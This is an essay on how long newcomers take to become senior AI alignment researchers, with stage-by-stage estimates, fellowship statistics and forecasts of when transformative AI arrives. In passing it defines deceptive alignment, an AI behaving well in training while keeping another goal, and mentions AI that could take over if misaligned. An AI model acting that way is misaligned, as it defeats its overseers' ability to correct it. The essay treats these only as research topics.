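# How Long It Takes to Train Senior AI Alignment Researchers, and What That Means if Transformative AI Is Near

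## The problem: money moves faster than people develop

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals and behave safely. It depends on a fairly small number of senior researchers, who choose the problems, lead the projects and supervise everyone else. A newcomer takes years to become one of them, and some forecasters expect AI that changes civilisation to arrive in about the same time. Funders therefore have to ask whether someone who starts training now will be ready before it arrives.

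Suppose a foundation sets aside 30 million dollars for alignment in December 2026, and its trustees expect transformative AI in perhaps three years. They could back people who already lead alignment projects, paying for their salaries, assistants and computing. They could train newcomers, for example through a fellowship that pays them to do research under a mentor for several months. Or they could recruit people with long experience in other fields who have never worked on alignment, such as a professor of machine learning or a physicist who has run a laboratory.

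Each grant takes about as long to make, but the results come at very different times. A researcher who already leads a project can start extra experiments within a month or two of the grant. A recent graduate might spend 2027 learning the basics and 2028 on a project that somebody else designed, and might still be a year or two short of leading one by the date the trustees expect transformative AI. The physicist knows how to run a laboratory but not which alignment questions it should work on, and it is hard to predict how long learning that will take. If the trustees expected transformative AI in 2040 instead, the graduate could have most of a decade of independent work before then.

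### The terms

The event the trustees have in mind is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some signs of it: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because it matters most for planning. Plans that produce results after it are likely to face serious disruption, so people mostly want results before then. The threshold is blurred, and even in hindsight people may disagree about the year the world crossed it.

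A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. "Short" timelines now mean arrival within a few years. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like ten to twenty years, roughly what "long" means today.

A senior researcher is someone who can choose worthwhile problems, lead a project without supervision and supervise others. This does not depend on age or title, so a gifted 26-year-old may qualify even if a professor who turned to alignment last spring does not. Lead time is the time from starting to train or recruit a person until that person works as a senior researcher. Publishing a first paper or getting a first job on a safety team does not end it. For the physicist, it begins with the first recruiting contact, because persuading someone to leave an established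 career also takes time.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Researchers have different strengths, which affect how long they take to mature. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS, a mentorship programme for newcomers to AI safety (the wider field that includes alignment), interviewed 31 researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others about the people they needed. From these interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) identified three types.

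Connectors create research agendas. They link theoretical arguments about how AI might go wrong to feasible experiments on current systems, and they use their own theories to choose among experiments. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples. Iterators advance an agenda by running many experiments, learning from each and moving quickly to the next. Ethan Perez is the central example, and Neel Nanda and Chris Olah are others. Amplifiers manage and scale teams. They know enough about the research to contribute usefully, but their main strengths are running projects and looking after people.

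Pure Connectors often take a long time to develop, according to yams and colleagues, because they must absorb and argue with many conceptual models before their own ideas are very useful. Iterators contribute far earlier, but that does not make them senior early, and some never lead a team. Amplifiers learn much of what they need to know in ordinary jobs outside the field.

"Senior" covers experienced Connectors, and experienced Iterators who have developed research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing before the results are in. Both must also be able to supervise others. An Amplifier counts as senior only if she can also choose which problems to work on, and many cannot. According to yams and colleagues, a good Amplifier is a lieutenant to someone with stronger taste. Organisations of ten to thirty staff wanted Amplifiers more than anyone else, but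 hiring one who cannot choose problems does not give the field another person who can set a research direction.

The types blur as people gain experience, and many established researchers don't fit neatly into any of them. Still, people with the strengths of every type may be rarer than people with only some of them. Several interviewees who were trying to hire had noticed that people with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. This is an unmeasured impression from a handful of employers, but it fits their difficulty filling the posts.

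Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, still used the three types in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Iterators remained the type most employers wanted, but Kidd expected Amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two because AI coding tools reduce the technical skill a researcher needs, leaving management as the scarcer ability.

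### The size of the field

Technical AI safety had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at nearly 70 organisations in September 2025, up from about 300 staff in 2022. The field is somewhat broader than alignment because it includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or secure them against attack. The largest groups were the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 50 people, and Anthropic, with about 40. More than half of the organisations had five people or fewer.

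The true number is probably higher. These figures cover organisations known for safety work and are partly guesses based on websites. For example, they include 10 people for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of its staff put the number nearer 18. They also miss what seem to be many academics who study safety outside these organisations. Of 954 papers on frontier AI safety in one tally for 2026, only 150 involved an organisation or funder from the dedicated field. A language model sorted those papers by title and abstract, so the boundary is rough, but sorting errors can't easily explain such a large gap.

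The count does not separate senior researchers from the rest. According to yams and colleagues, most small organisations grew around the ideas of a single Connector, so one to three senior researchers per organisation seems a fair guess. That gives roughly 70 to 200, plus an unknown number of academics. If that is roughly right, ten more senior researchers would enlarge the group by 5 to 14 per cent.

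### Forecasts of the arrival date

Forecasters differ by decades and forecast different events, some of which would come before transformative AI. Several of the newest figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who revised their forecasts in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give another, from an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ryan Greenblatt published his forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

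| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median: end of 2028 | Rodriguez and Cox |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median: early 2029 or sooner | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research |
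| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | January 2026 | AI that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Median: mid-2033 | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median: 2038 | Ord |
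| Ege Erdil | Reported March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median: 2045 | Ord |

In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was still 2030. The August median, less than two and a half years away, comes from a reader's comment, which the authors replied to without correcting the number. Their August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they tend to be early as predictions of what will happen.

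FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a set of named forecasters, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 also moved to an earlier date. In July, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and thought it was less decisive than it looked, because AI had improved fastest at clearly specified coding tasks, and coding is only one part of AI research.

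A median also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he gives about a one-in-ten chance of arrival within the trustees' three years. Kokotajlo's forecast, as of March, gave a 28% chance by January 2029. Ord concludes that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

### Spending and experience

Spending can change within weeks. Trustees can double an alignment budget at a single meeting, and a grant to people they already know can go out the following month. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, according to yams and colleagues. But the hiring managers Kidd talks to say they have the money and a clear need, and that candidates do not meet their bar. I discount his account a little because he runs a programme that trains people for those jobs, though he is passing on what employers tell him.

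More money cannot give a researcher in 2026 the judgement they will have in 2030. An Iterator becomes senior by predicting how experiments will turn out, running them, and finding out where the predictions were wrong, over many projects. A Connector needs to study and to argue at length with other researchers. Money can speed up the experiments, and it can pay for a good mentor if one is free, though mentors are scarce. A funder can also hire someone who already has the judgement, but then some other project usually loses that person.

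Let L be the lead time and T the time until transformative AI arrives, both in years. A person who starts today does T − L senior-years of work before it arrives, or none if L is greater than T, where a senior-year is the work one senior researcher does in a year. For example, if L is four years, someone who starts in December 2026 becomes senior in December 2030. She will have done no senior work if transformative AI arrives in early 2029, seven and a half years of it if AI arrives in the middle of 2038 (Ord's median year), and fourteen and a half if it arrives in the middle of 2045 (Erdil's). A researcher who is already senior in December 2026 will have done about two, eleven and a half, and eighteen and a half years of work by those same dates.

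This leaves out the work people do before they become senior. Iterators can contribute a lot in that time, because even inexperienced ones make strong contributions to teams with a backlog of experiments, while inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little.

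## From newcomer to independent researcher: the stages and how long each takes

The lead time L is the sum of several periods of learning, some much easier to shorten than others. This section uses the example of the recent graduate whom the foundation might train. She starts in December 2026, can program and knows some mathematics, but has never worked on alignment. No survey seems to have followed newcomers all the way to senior work, so most of the durations below are estimates based on programme dates, individual careers and working researchers' written accounts of learning the job.

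### Learning the subject

A newcomer first has to find out what alignment researchers worry about and whether she wants to work on it. Many people do this through a reading course. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS recalled a six-week, part-time reading group, followed by a two-month research project in the programme's five-person pilot.

She can move on when she understands the main ways AI training might go wrong well enough to pick a kind of research. One of these is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training while keeping a different goal. Kidd warned applicants on The Cognitive Revolution that someone who has never heard of the idea will struggle to impress a mentor who studies deception. Three months is a fair estimate for this stage, which takes her to March 2027.

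The newcomer's next stage is technical preparation. She learns to train and modify neural networks, run experiments on a language model, and distrust results that look too good. She is ready to move on when she can run a small experiment alone and notice when it has gone wrong. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, someone who already programs can learn the basics in about a month and then spend a few weeks on small throwaway projects.

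Some people go faster still. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, writes that her colleague Max Nadeau, as a student, had three weeks to learn the material of a machine-learning bootcamp before helping to teach it. He already had some practical experience. Most newcomers have more to learn, and many study alongside a job or a degree, so nine months is a more typical estimate. That takes the graduate to the end of 2027.

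### Working on other people's problems

In a fellowship she usually works on a problem her mentor helped choose. She learns to carry one question from the first experiment to a public write-up. According to Kidd, employers want to see a finished piece of work and a reference from a researcher they trust, so those get her to the next stage.

The wait for a project to start can be longer than the project itself. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 programme on 7 June and ran it for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, so a successful applicant finished six months after the deadline. The graduate can study during the wait, but she can't learn from the mentor until the project starts. If her wait and project together also take six months, she finishes in June 2028.

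In her first job she follows somebody else's plan. She learns to produce results colleagues can rely on, and she sees several projects succeed or fail up close. Her manager has to trust her with a project of her own before she can move on. Kidd says fast-growing teams look for people who can soon take on that responsibility because their managers are already stretched, and he recalls a manager at Anthropic with 18 reports. She may get a project early because nobody else is free to lead it, but a manager with 18 reports has little time to explain why an idea is weak. This stage takes an estimated eighteen months, including the job search, though there is little direct evidence for that figure. On that estimate, she finishes in December 2029, when the trustees expect transformative AI.

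### Leading, choosing and supervising

Leading a project means deciding every week what to try next, and recognising when an approach has failed. She has learned to do this once she has taken a question to a result that other researchers use, without her manager rescuing the project. A year is a reasonable estimate for someone who has watched others lead projects, so she reaches this stage at the end of 2030.

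An agenda is a series of problems in which each result helps to decide what comes next. To set one, she needs a view of what would make advanced AI safer and a way to find out if that view is wrong. The best sign that she can do this is that capable people choose to work on her problems and still find them worthwhile after the first disappointing results. This stage might take another year, to December 2031, but that estimate is the weakest of them all. Connectors may begin developing an agenda long before they can run a team, and some excellent Iterators never want an agenda of their own.

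Learning to supervise overlaps with both of these stages. A researcher will probably help an intern or a fellow while she is still leading her first projects, so it need not add time. Her early supervision may be poor, though. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, the mentors who had helped them least generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

### Why research taste comes slowly

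The early stages are quick partly because newcomers discover their mistakes quickly. A newcomer may find a bug in her code within minutes, and most small experiments give an answer within days. But she may not know for months whether she chose a good problem.

In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, compares learning research taste to training a neural network on very little data. He uses "research taste" to include decisions in the middle of a project, such as which odd result to pursue or when to give up. He advises newcomers to concentrate first on coding, running experiments, analysing data and reporting simple results, which they can learn sooner. Judgement about which problem to choose, or which direction to take a whole line of research, comes last because the feedback takes months or even years.

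Suppose a new researcher needs five months to learn whether she chose a good problem. If she works on one project at a time, she gets this feedback two or three times a year, or about eight times in her first three and a half years of research. In the same period she could run several hundred experiments that each finish within a day.

She also learns little from eight outcomes. Suppose one researcher's chosen problems work out half the time and another's work out a quarter of the time. Over eight projects, the first has about a 36% chance of three or fewer successes, and the second has about a 32% chance of three or more, so someone who only counted successes would often confuse them.

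A new researcher can learn more from each project by studying why it went as it did. Nanda recommends writing down predictions beforehand and reviewing them afterwards. He thinks a mentor is perhaps the biggest help, because a mentor can criticise an idea on the day she proposes it. He suggests guessing the mentor's answer before asking, then working out where the two lines of reasoning diverged. In alignment, however, mentors are partly guessing too, because researchers can test a method on today's models but not yet on transformative AI. A student who copies a mentor's taste may therefore copy the mentor's mistakes as well.

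Confidence is a poor guide to a researcher's progress. Nanda finds that people generally become convinced of their ideas well before the ideas deserve it, and that watching a few of their favourite ideas fail tends to help correct this. So if a second-year researcher feels ready to set an agenda, that is only weak evidence that they are.

### Doctorates and first grants

Better records exist for established sciences. People who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and their median age was 30.8. These figures come from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. Counting from the start of graduate school, including any separate master's degree, the computer science median was 7.0 years. For mathematicians,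 the median was 5.3 years from the start of the doctoral programme, and the median age was 29.3. By comparison, the median age of MATS fellows is 27, and about 15% already have a doctorate.

Most scientists don't run their own research until years after their doctorate. A postdoc, a temporary research job under a senior scientist, commonly adds two to five years. Biomedical scientists in the United States have typically been in their early forties when they won their first major grant of their own from the National Institutes of Health, more than ten years older than the median biologist finishing a doctorate. Both figures are much rougher than the doctoral ones.

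If alignment researchers needed that long, training newcomers would be pointless on all but the longest timelines. But scientists spend much of that time on things other than learning. They wait for a limited number of permanent posts and grants, and often wait many months for journals to publish the papers on which hiring and funding decisions depend. Universities also require courses, teaching and a thesis, even when a student doesn't need them to do research. Across the science and engineering fields that NCSES lists, the median time from starting a doctoral programme to finishing it ranges only from 4.9 to 6.0 years. Mathematics and psychology differ by no more than half a year, and the gap would probably be larger if the time depended mainly on how hard each subject is to learn. Funding periods and degree rules are a more likely explanation.

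The path to a doctorate has also been slow to shorten. According to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, the median time from a bachelor's degree to a science or engineering doctorate fell from 9.3 years in 1994 to 8.0 in 2014 and was still 8.0 in 2024. Alignment has fewer formal requirements, so a capable person can lead a project as soon as an employer or a funder trusts them with one.

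In other ways the academic figures may be too low. They include only people who finished. A doctorate also shows that someone can complete research with a supervisor's help, not that they can choose problems for a team. And physics students have textbooks, standard methods and broad agreement about which questions matter, while alignment researchers still disagree about the central problems. A newcomer to alignment therefore has to learn to judge between rival agendas as well as work within one.

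### Fast cases, and why they mislead

Marius Hobbhahn went from his first safety research to running an organisation in about a year, and that was about eight years after someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of very capable AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He took bachelor's degrees in computer science and cognitive science at the same time, then a master's in machine learning, and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. According to Bergal, he began safety research in 2022 with a grant, alongside the doctorate. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

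Nanda's rise was quick too. He graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships and joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah. By February 2023, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), he had left to do independent research and write teaching materials. By April 2025 he had supervised more than 20 papers, as he mentions in *How I think about my research process*. Kidd's path was even shorter. He took part in the MATS pilot in the winter of 2021–22, and by mid-2022 he was helping to run the programme and choosing its mentors. But he already had a physics doctorate and had run a student group for several years, and he thinks of himself as closer to an Amplifier than a research lead.

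Kidd calls Nanda and Olah prodigies and considers Hobbhahn comparable, so a funder can't expect the next fifty trainees to match them. Examples like these would mislead even if the people were less unusual.

If 100 newcomers start together, and ten become senior after two years, thirty after six, and sixty never, someone who looks for senior researchers three years after the start will find only the first ten. They may then conclude that training takes two years. This mistake is especially likely in alignment because the field has grown so fast that many people in it have not yet had time to become senior at the slower pace.

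MATS has also become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 but only 4.3% in the summer of 2025, according to a comment by Kidd under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). If recent fellows advance quickly, that is partly because of the skills they already had when they applied.

There is little data on whole cohorts. MATS reported in 2026 that about 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Those alumni were one to four years past their fellowship, which suggests that a minority can take on a great deal of responsibility within a few years. But co-founding a start-up is a loose measure of seniority, because a co-founder may mainly run the business, and an equally able researcher may instead lead a team at a large company. The 2024 survey recorded jobs and publications but not how long it took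 anyone to lead a team. Its response rate was 46%, and people who had left the field may well have been less likely to answer.

### Building a programme takes time too

All of this assumes the graduate has somewhere to train. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, worked through the delays when a programme does not yet exist. In the example, the founder of a local AI safety group needs two years to develop good activities and two more to scale them up, and the group then runs for five years. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and then do effective research for five more, which brings the total to nineteen years.

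Those nineteen years run until the last members finish their research, so the first results come much sooner. If the foundation started such a group in December 2026, people who joined once the activities were good would be capable researchers by December 2033, and the last to join would be ready in December 2040. A free place in an existing fellowship would save the graduate the first two years. If timelines are short, a new programme looks much worse than an extra place in an existing one, even if both teach equally well.

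Leong made up the figure of five years of training as an illustration, and allowed that people might need ten to become effective. Justis, a commenter, had the impression that many of the leading safety researchers were strong almost immediately or after about a year. A commenter on Bergal's essay likewise reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. These views conflict less than they seem to, because people can do useful work on somebody else's project years before they are able to choose projects for others.

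### The durations together

The stages in the table add up to about two years on the fast path, five on the typical one and ten on the slow one. The graduate would become senior at the end of 2028, 2031 or 2036. If transformative AI arrives in December 2029, she would have about a year of senior work before it on the fast path and none on the others.

Someone who already has a doctorate in machine learning can skip much of the preparation, which is why Hobbhahn's year from first research to founding Apollo is shorter than the fast path here. On the slow path, preparation, a supervised project and a first job together take five and a half years, about as long as a computer science doctorate. All three columns describe only people who eventually become senior, which many newcomers won't.

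| Stage | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with the subject | 1 month (estimate) | 3 months (estimate) | 1 year (estimate) |
| Technical preparation | 2 months (estimate) | 9 months (estimate) | 2 years (estimate) |
| Supervised project | 10 weeks (length of the autumn 2026 MATS programme) | 6 months (same programme, from application deadline to finish) | 1 year (estimate) |
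| First job, including the search | 6 months (estimate) | 18 months (estimate) | 2.5 years (estimate) |
| Leading a project | 6 months (estimate) | 1 year (estimate) | 18 months (estimate) |
| Setting an agenda | 6 months (estimate) | 1 year (estimate) | 2 years (estimate) |
| Supervising others | No extra time (estimate) | No extra time (estimate) | No extra time (estimate) |
| **Total** | **About 2 years (estimate)** | **About 5 years (estimate)** | **About 10 years (estimate)** |

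## Training programmes and the shortage of mentors

The supervised project is the easiest stage of the graduate's training to fund, and funders usually do so through a fellowship. Fellowships have multiplied, and more than two thousand people may finish one in 2026. Most of them will then need an experienced researcher to supervise their next few years of work, and few people in the field can do that.

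### From application to placement

MATS is one of the largest full-time fellowships, and most of the others work in a similar way. Applications for the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026. According to MATS, applicants write short answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical research applicants who pass this round then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. Next they rank the groups they would like to join. The mentors read the applications, often interview candidates or set them a task, and then rank the candidates.

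The final match uses both rankings, so mentors have a great deal of control over who gets in. They are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them take someone they don't want.

In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start of the programme. Fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Other mentors assign the project and let the fellow decide how to carry it out. Arthur Conmy, who mentors fellows in interpretability, looks for people who already work fast, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed. That is sensible for a twelve-week project, but it also means a fellow can finish with a good paper and very little practice at choosing a problem.

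Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and messages in between. Most also meet a research manager every week, who keeps track of the project and helps when it gets stuck. At that minimum, a twelve-week fellowship includes twelve hours of individual meetings with a senior researcher.

Fellows who want to continue can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work, and about 75% of fellows continue. Because extensions last much longer than the main programme, they make up about 60% of the total time people spend as MATS fellows. Fellows should need much less direction by this stage, so in a long extension they learn some of what they would learn in a first job.

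Fellows start getting help with their next job before the fellowship ends. Mentors write references, and some hire the fellows they have supervised. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs the Astra fellowship, also has staff who help fellows find jobs or start organisations, as its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* explains.

### Length, cost and results

The table compares MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship for people who want to work on its safety research questions. The figure for the Anthropic fellows' weekly stipend comes from a University of Chicago listing for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and the figure for the MATS stipend comes from the MATS announcement for summer 2026.

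| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program | Astra, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most fellows | 4 months | About 5 months |
| Intake | 120 fellows and 100 mentors | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Not published |
| Stipend | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week | $8,400 a month |
| Computing | $12,000 | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month |
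| Reported results | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 65% published their work; over 35% joined Anthropic | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Sources | MATS, MATS, MATS | Anthropic, University of Chicago | Constellation |

Stipend and computing for the whole programme cost about $125,000 per person at Anthropic and up to $117,000 at Astra. Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, gave a much lower figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow. The MATS extension costs another $15,680 a month for stipend, housing and computing, at the rates on MATS's *Summer 2022* page, where the computing allowance matches the one for autumn 2026. If Kidd's figure leaves out the extension, a MATS place with a six-month extension costs about $135,000, though it lasts nine months.

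The foundation's $30 million would pay for about 735 extra places at $40,800 each, enough for six more cohorts the size of the summer 2026 one. Each cohort would need about 100 mentors.

The results in the table measure different things. Anthropic's 35% includes only people hired by one company, and many other fellows went to safety jobs elsewhere. Astra's 80% is for its first cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, so it is weak evidence about the people who started in September 2026. All three organisations also use these numbers to attract applicants or money.

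### Staying in the field and becoming senior

The MATS figure of 75% is useful to funders as a measure of how many people stayed, but it doesn't measure how many became senior. Someone who has spent four years running other people's experiments counts towards it the same as someone who leads a team.

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication because it relies on AI tools and quick judgements about what counts as a safety job. The data also cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so the true share working in AI safety is probably lower.

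*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, has the closest thing to a measure of seniority. Mentors in that programme assessed 56 of the fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16% could found a new research organisation. These are guesses about potential, and founding an organisation isn't quite the same as being senior, but the gap between 77% and 16% is large. The fellows also rated themselves on a ten-point scale before and after the programme. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points for research taste and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge.

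Some fellows do become senior. Aryan Bhatt, who worked under Buck Shlegeris as an Astra fellow, now runs a team at Redwood Research and mentors Astra fellows himself, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

### What participants would have done otherwise

Fellowships choose people who already look likely to succeed, so some of their alumni would have become alignment researchers anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist, more than a third named independent alignment research (24% without a mentor and 13% with one). About 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said they would have been taking classes.

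In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines slight doubts with strong ones. About 24% said the programme had brought a publication forward by at least a month, and 10% by more than six months. 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, considers that last number perhaps the most significant in the survey, because people who would do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found their own way into the field (*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, 2026). She checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

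Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should be about equally able, and anyone can look up their jobs eighteen months later. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their records. One commenter, who has rated hundreds of applicants for the training programme ML4Good, objected that the top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve together, and that a comparison at the cutoff leaves them out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She acknowledges that a funder could use her comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme is worth running.

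Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that the main goal of MATS is to get people into AI safety careers faster, not to find people who would never have been hired otherwise. Speed is what matters for lead time, because if a fellowship takes six months off L, each fellow who becomes senior in time does an extra half a senior-year of work before transformative AI arrives. But an earlier first paper is only weak evidence that a fellowship shortens L, since the slow stages come later.

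### The interviews with employers

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up the results. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the sample, which included AI companies, non-profit groups, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman summarises impressions without counting how many people held each view, so the results can't show how common each problem is. Relatively few interviews concerned policy work.

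The main finding was that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise others well, even when they have enough funding. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and an organisation that hires more juniors than that overloads its senior researchers.

Because mentors are scarce, employers want people who can set a direction, work alone and contribute almost immediately, which usually means people who are already senior. A bad hire would take up supervision they can't spare, so they rely on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher whose standards they know, more than on degrees, interviews or even publications.

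It makes sense for each organisation to hire people who can already work independently. But if they all do, few of them will give newcomers the years of supervised work they need to become independent, and the shortage of senior researchers will continue.

MATS has an interest in the subject because it raises money to train newcomers, but a shortage of supervisors is awkward for such a programme to report, which makes the finding more believable. It also fits with what Rocket and colleagues heard two years earlier, when 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would slow their own projects. The one exception in the newer interviews was that some large organisations clearly had room to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on staff numbers.

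Employers also complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can work independently. A fellow who does well may have good judgement or may be good at carrying out an attentive mentor's judgement, and the resulting paper can look the same either way. The difference appears when the mentor stops choosing the next step, which may never happen in twelve weeks.

Far more people finish fellowships each year than there are senior researchers to mentor them. Weronika Żurek, whose review of hiring needs Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If technical AI safety has perhaps 70 to 200 senior researchers, that would mean 10 to 36 new fellows a year for each one.

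That ratio overstates the problem somewhat. Some of those fellows work on policy, and some are counted more than once, since about a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. Many programmes are also much lighter than MATS. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. It finds enough mentors by accepting people with less experience, typically at about the level of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, who give two to ten hours a week. More people get to do a first project this way, but mentors who have only recently learned to run a project can't teach much about choosing one. Even if only a quarter of Żurek's fellows wanted a full-time technical job, that would be 500 or more people, compared with about 620 full-time staff in the whole field in September 2025.

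### How fast the number of senior researchers can grow

Suppose each senior researcher trains n people every L years, a share s of those people become senior, and all the existing senior researchers keep working. After L years, each senior researcher has produced ns new ones, so the total has multiplied by (1 + ns). The annual growth rate is (1 + ns)^(1/L) − 1.

With n = 2 and s = 0.25, four seniors train eight people and two of the eight become senior, so the number of seniors grows by half in each cycle. The table shows the result for a field that has 100 senior researchers in December 2026.

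| Lead time L | Growth per year | First new seniors | Seniors by December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | December 2028 | 759 |
| 3 years | 14% | December 2029 | 338 |
| 5 years | 8% | December 2031 | 225 |

The yearly rates are averages over whole cycles, so they don't show the initial wait. A cohort that starts today produces no seniors until L years have passed, however many people are in it. If transformative AI arrives in December 2029 and L is two years, the field gets 50 extra seniors with a year of work each, or 100 if the number of trainees doubles. If L is three or five years, the cohort does no senior-level work before that date, even with twice as many trainees.

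Some people who began training between 2021 and 2025 will become senior researchers before then. A grant made now can help them get there sooner, but it can't increase the number of people who started in those years.

The assumption that 25% of trainees become senior may be too generous. If only 16% do, the same proportion that mentors thought could found an organisation, growth with a five-year lead time falls from 8% to 6% a year. If 25% become senior but 5% of senior researchers quit or move to other work each year, growth with the same lead time is about 5% a year.

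The value of n is harder to estimate because it depends on how long each trainee needs close supervision. A senior researcher who can supervise two people at a time, and must do so for all five years, trains two per cycle. If trainees need close supervision for only half that time, the researcher can take on a second pair, which raises n to 4. Growth then approaches 15% a year, or somewhat less because the second pair finishes later. For a short project, n can be far higher. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS. If only one in twenty became senior, he would have added three senior researchers to the field. But other people have to supervise the 60 fellows after they leave him, and employers say they lack the capacity to supervise researchers at that stage.

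Staff numbers roughly doubled between 2022 and September 2025, growing about 27% a year, which is much faster than the number of seniors can grow in the five-year case. If staff numbers kept growing at that rate while the number of seniors grew at 8% a year, the number of staff per senior would more than double in five years. One way to avoid this is to recruit experienced people from other fields, since they don't need a mentor for the whole of L.

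### Ways to shorten the delay

Longer placements are the obvious answer to the complaint that three months is too short. A fellow who stays for a year sees more of her choices succeed or fail, and her mentor can gradually let her make more of them herself. Several programmes already run longer than the main phase of MATS, including OpenAI's, which lasts from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The results of longer stays look decent. Of 36 fellows in a four-month MATS extension in 2024, 75% published something, though that could be a blog post or code.

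Longer fellowships take more mentor time per fellow. A mentor with one free hour a week can supervise four fellows a year for twelve weeks each, or one fellow for the whole year. Four short projects are better for identifying promising researchers, while one long project is better for turning a promising researcher into a senior one. MATS combines the two by offering extensions, but when three-quarters of fellows continue, the extensions don't concentrate mentor time on a few people. A programme designed mainly to produce senior researchers would probably extend fewer fellowships, and for longer. Kidd has proposed something similar for researchers who are already senior, a residency of one to two years.

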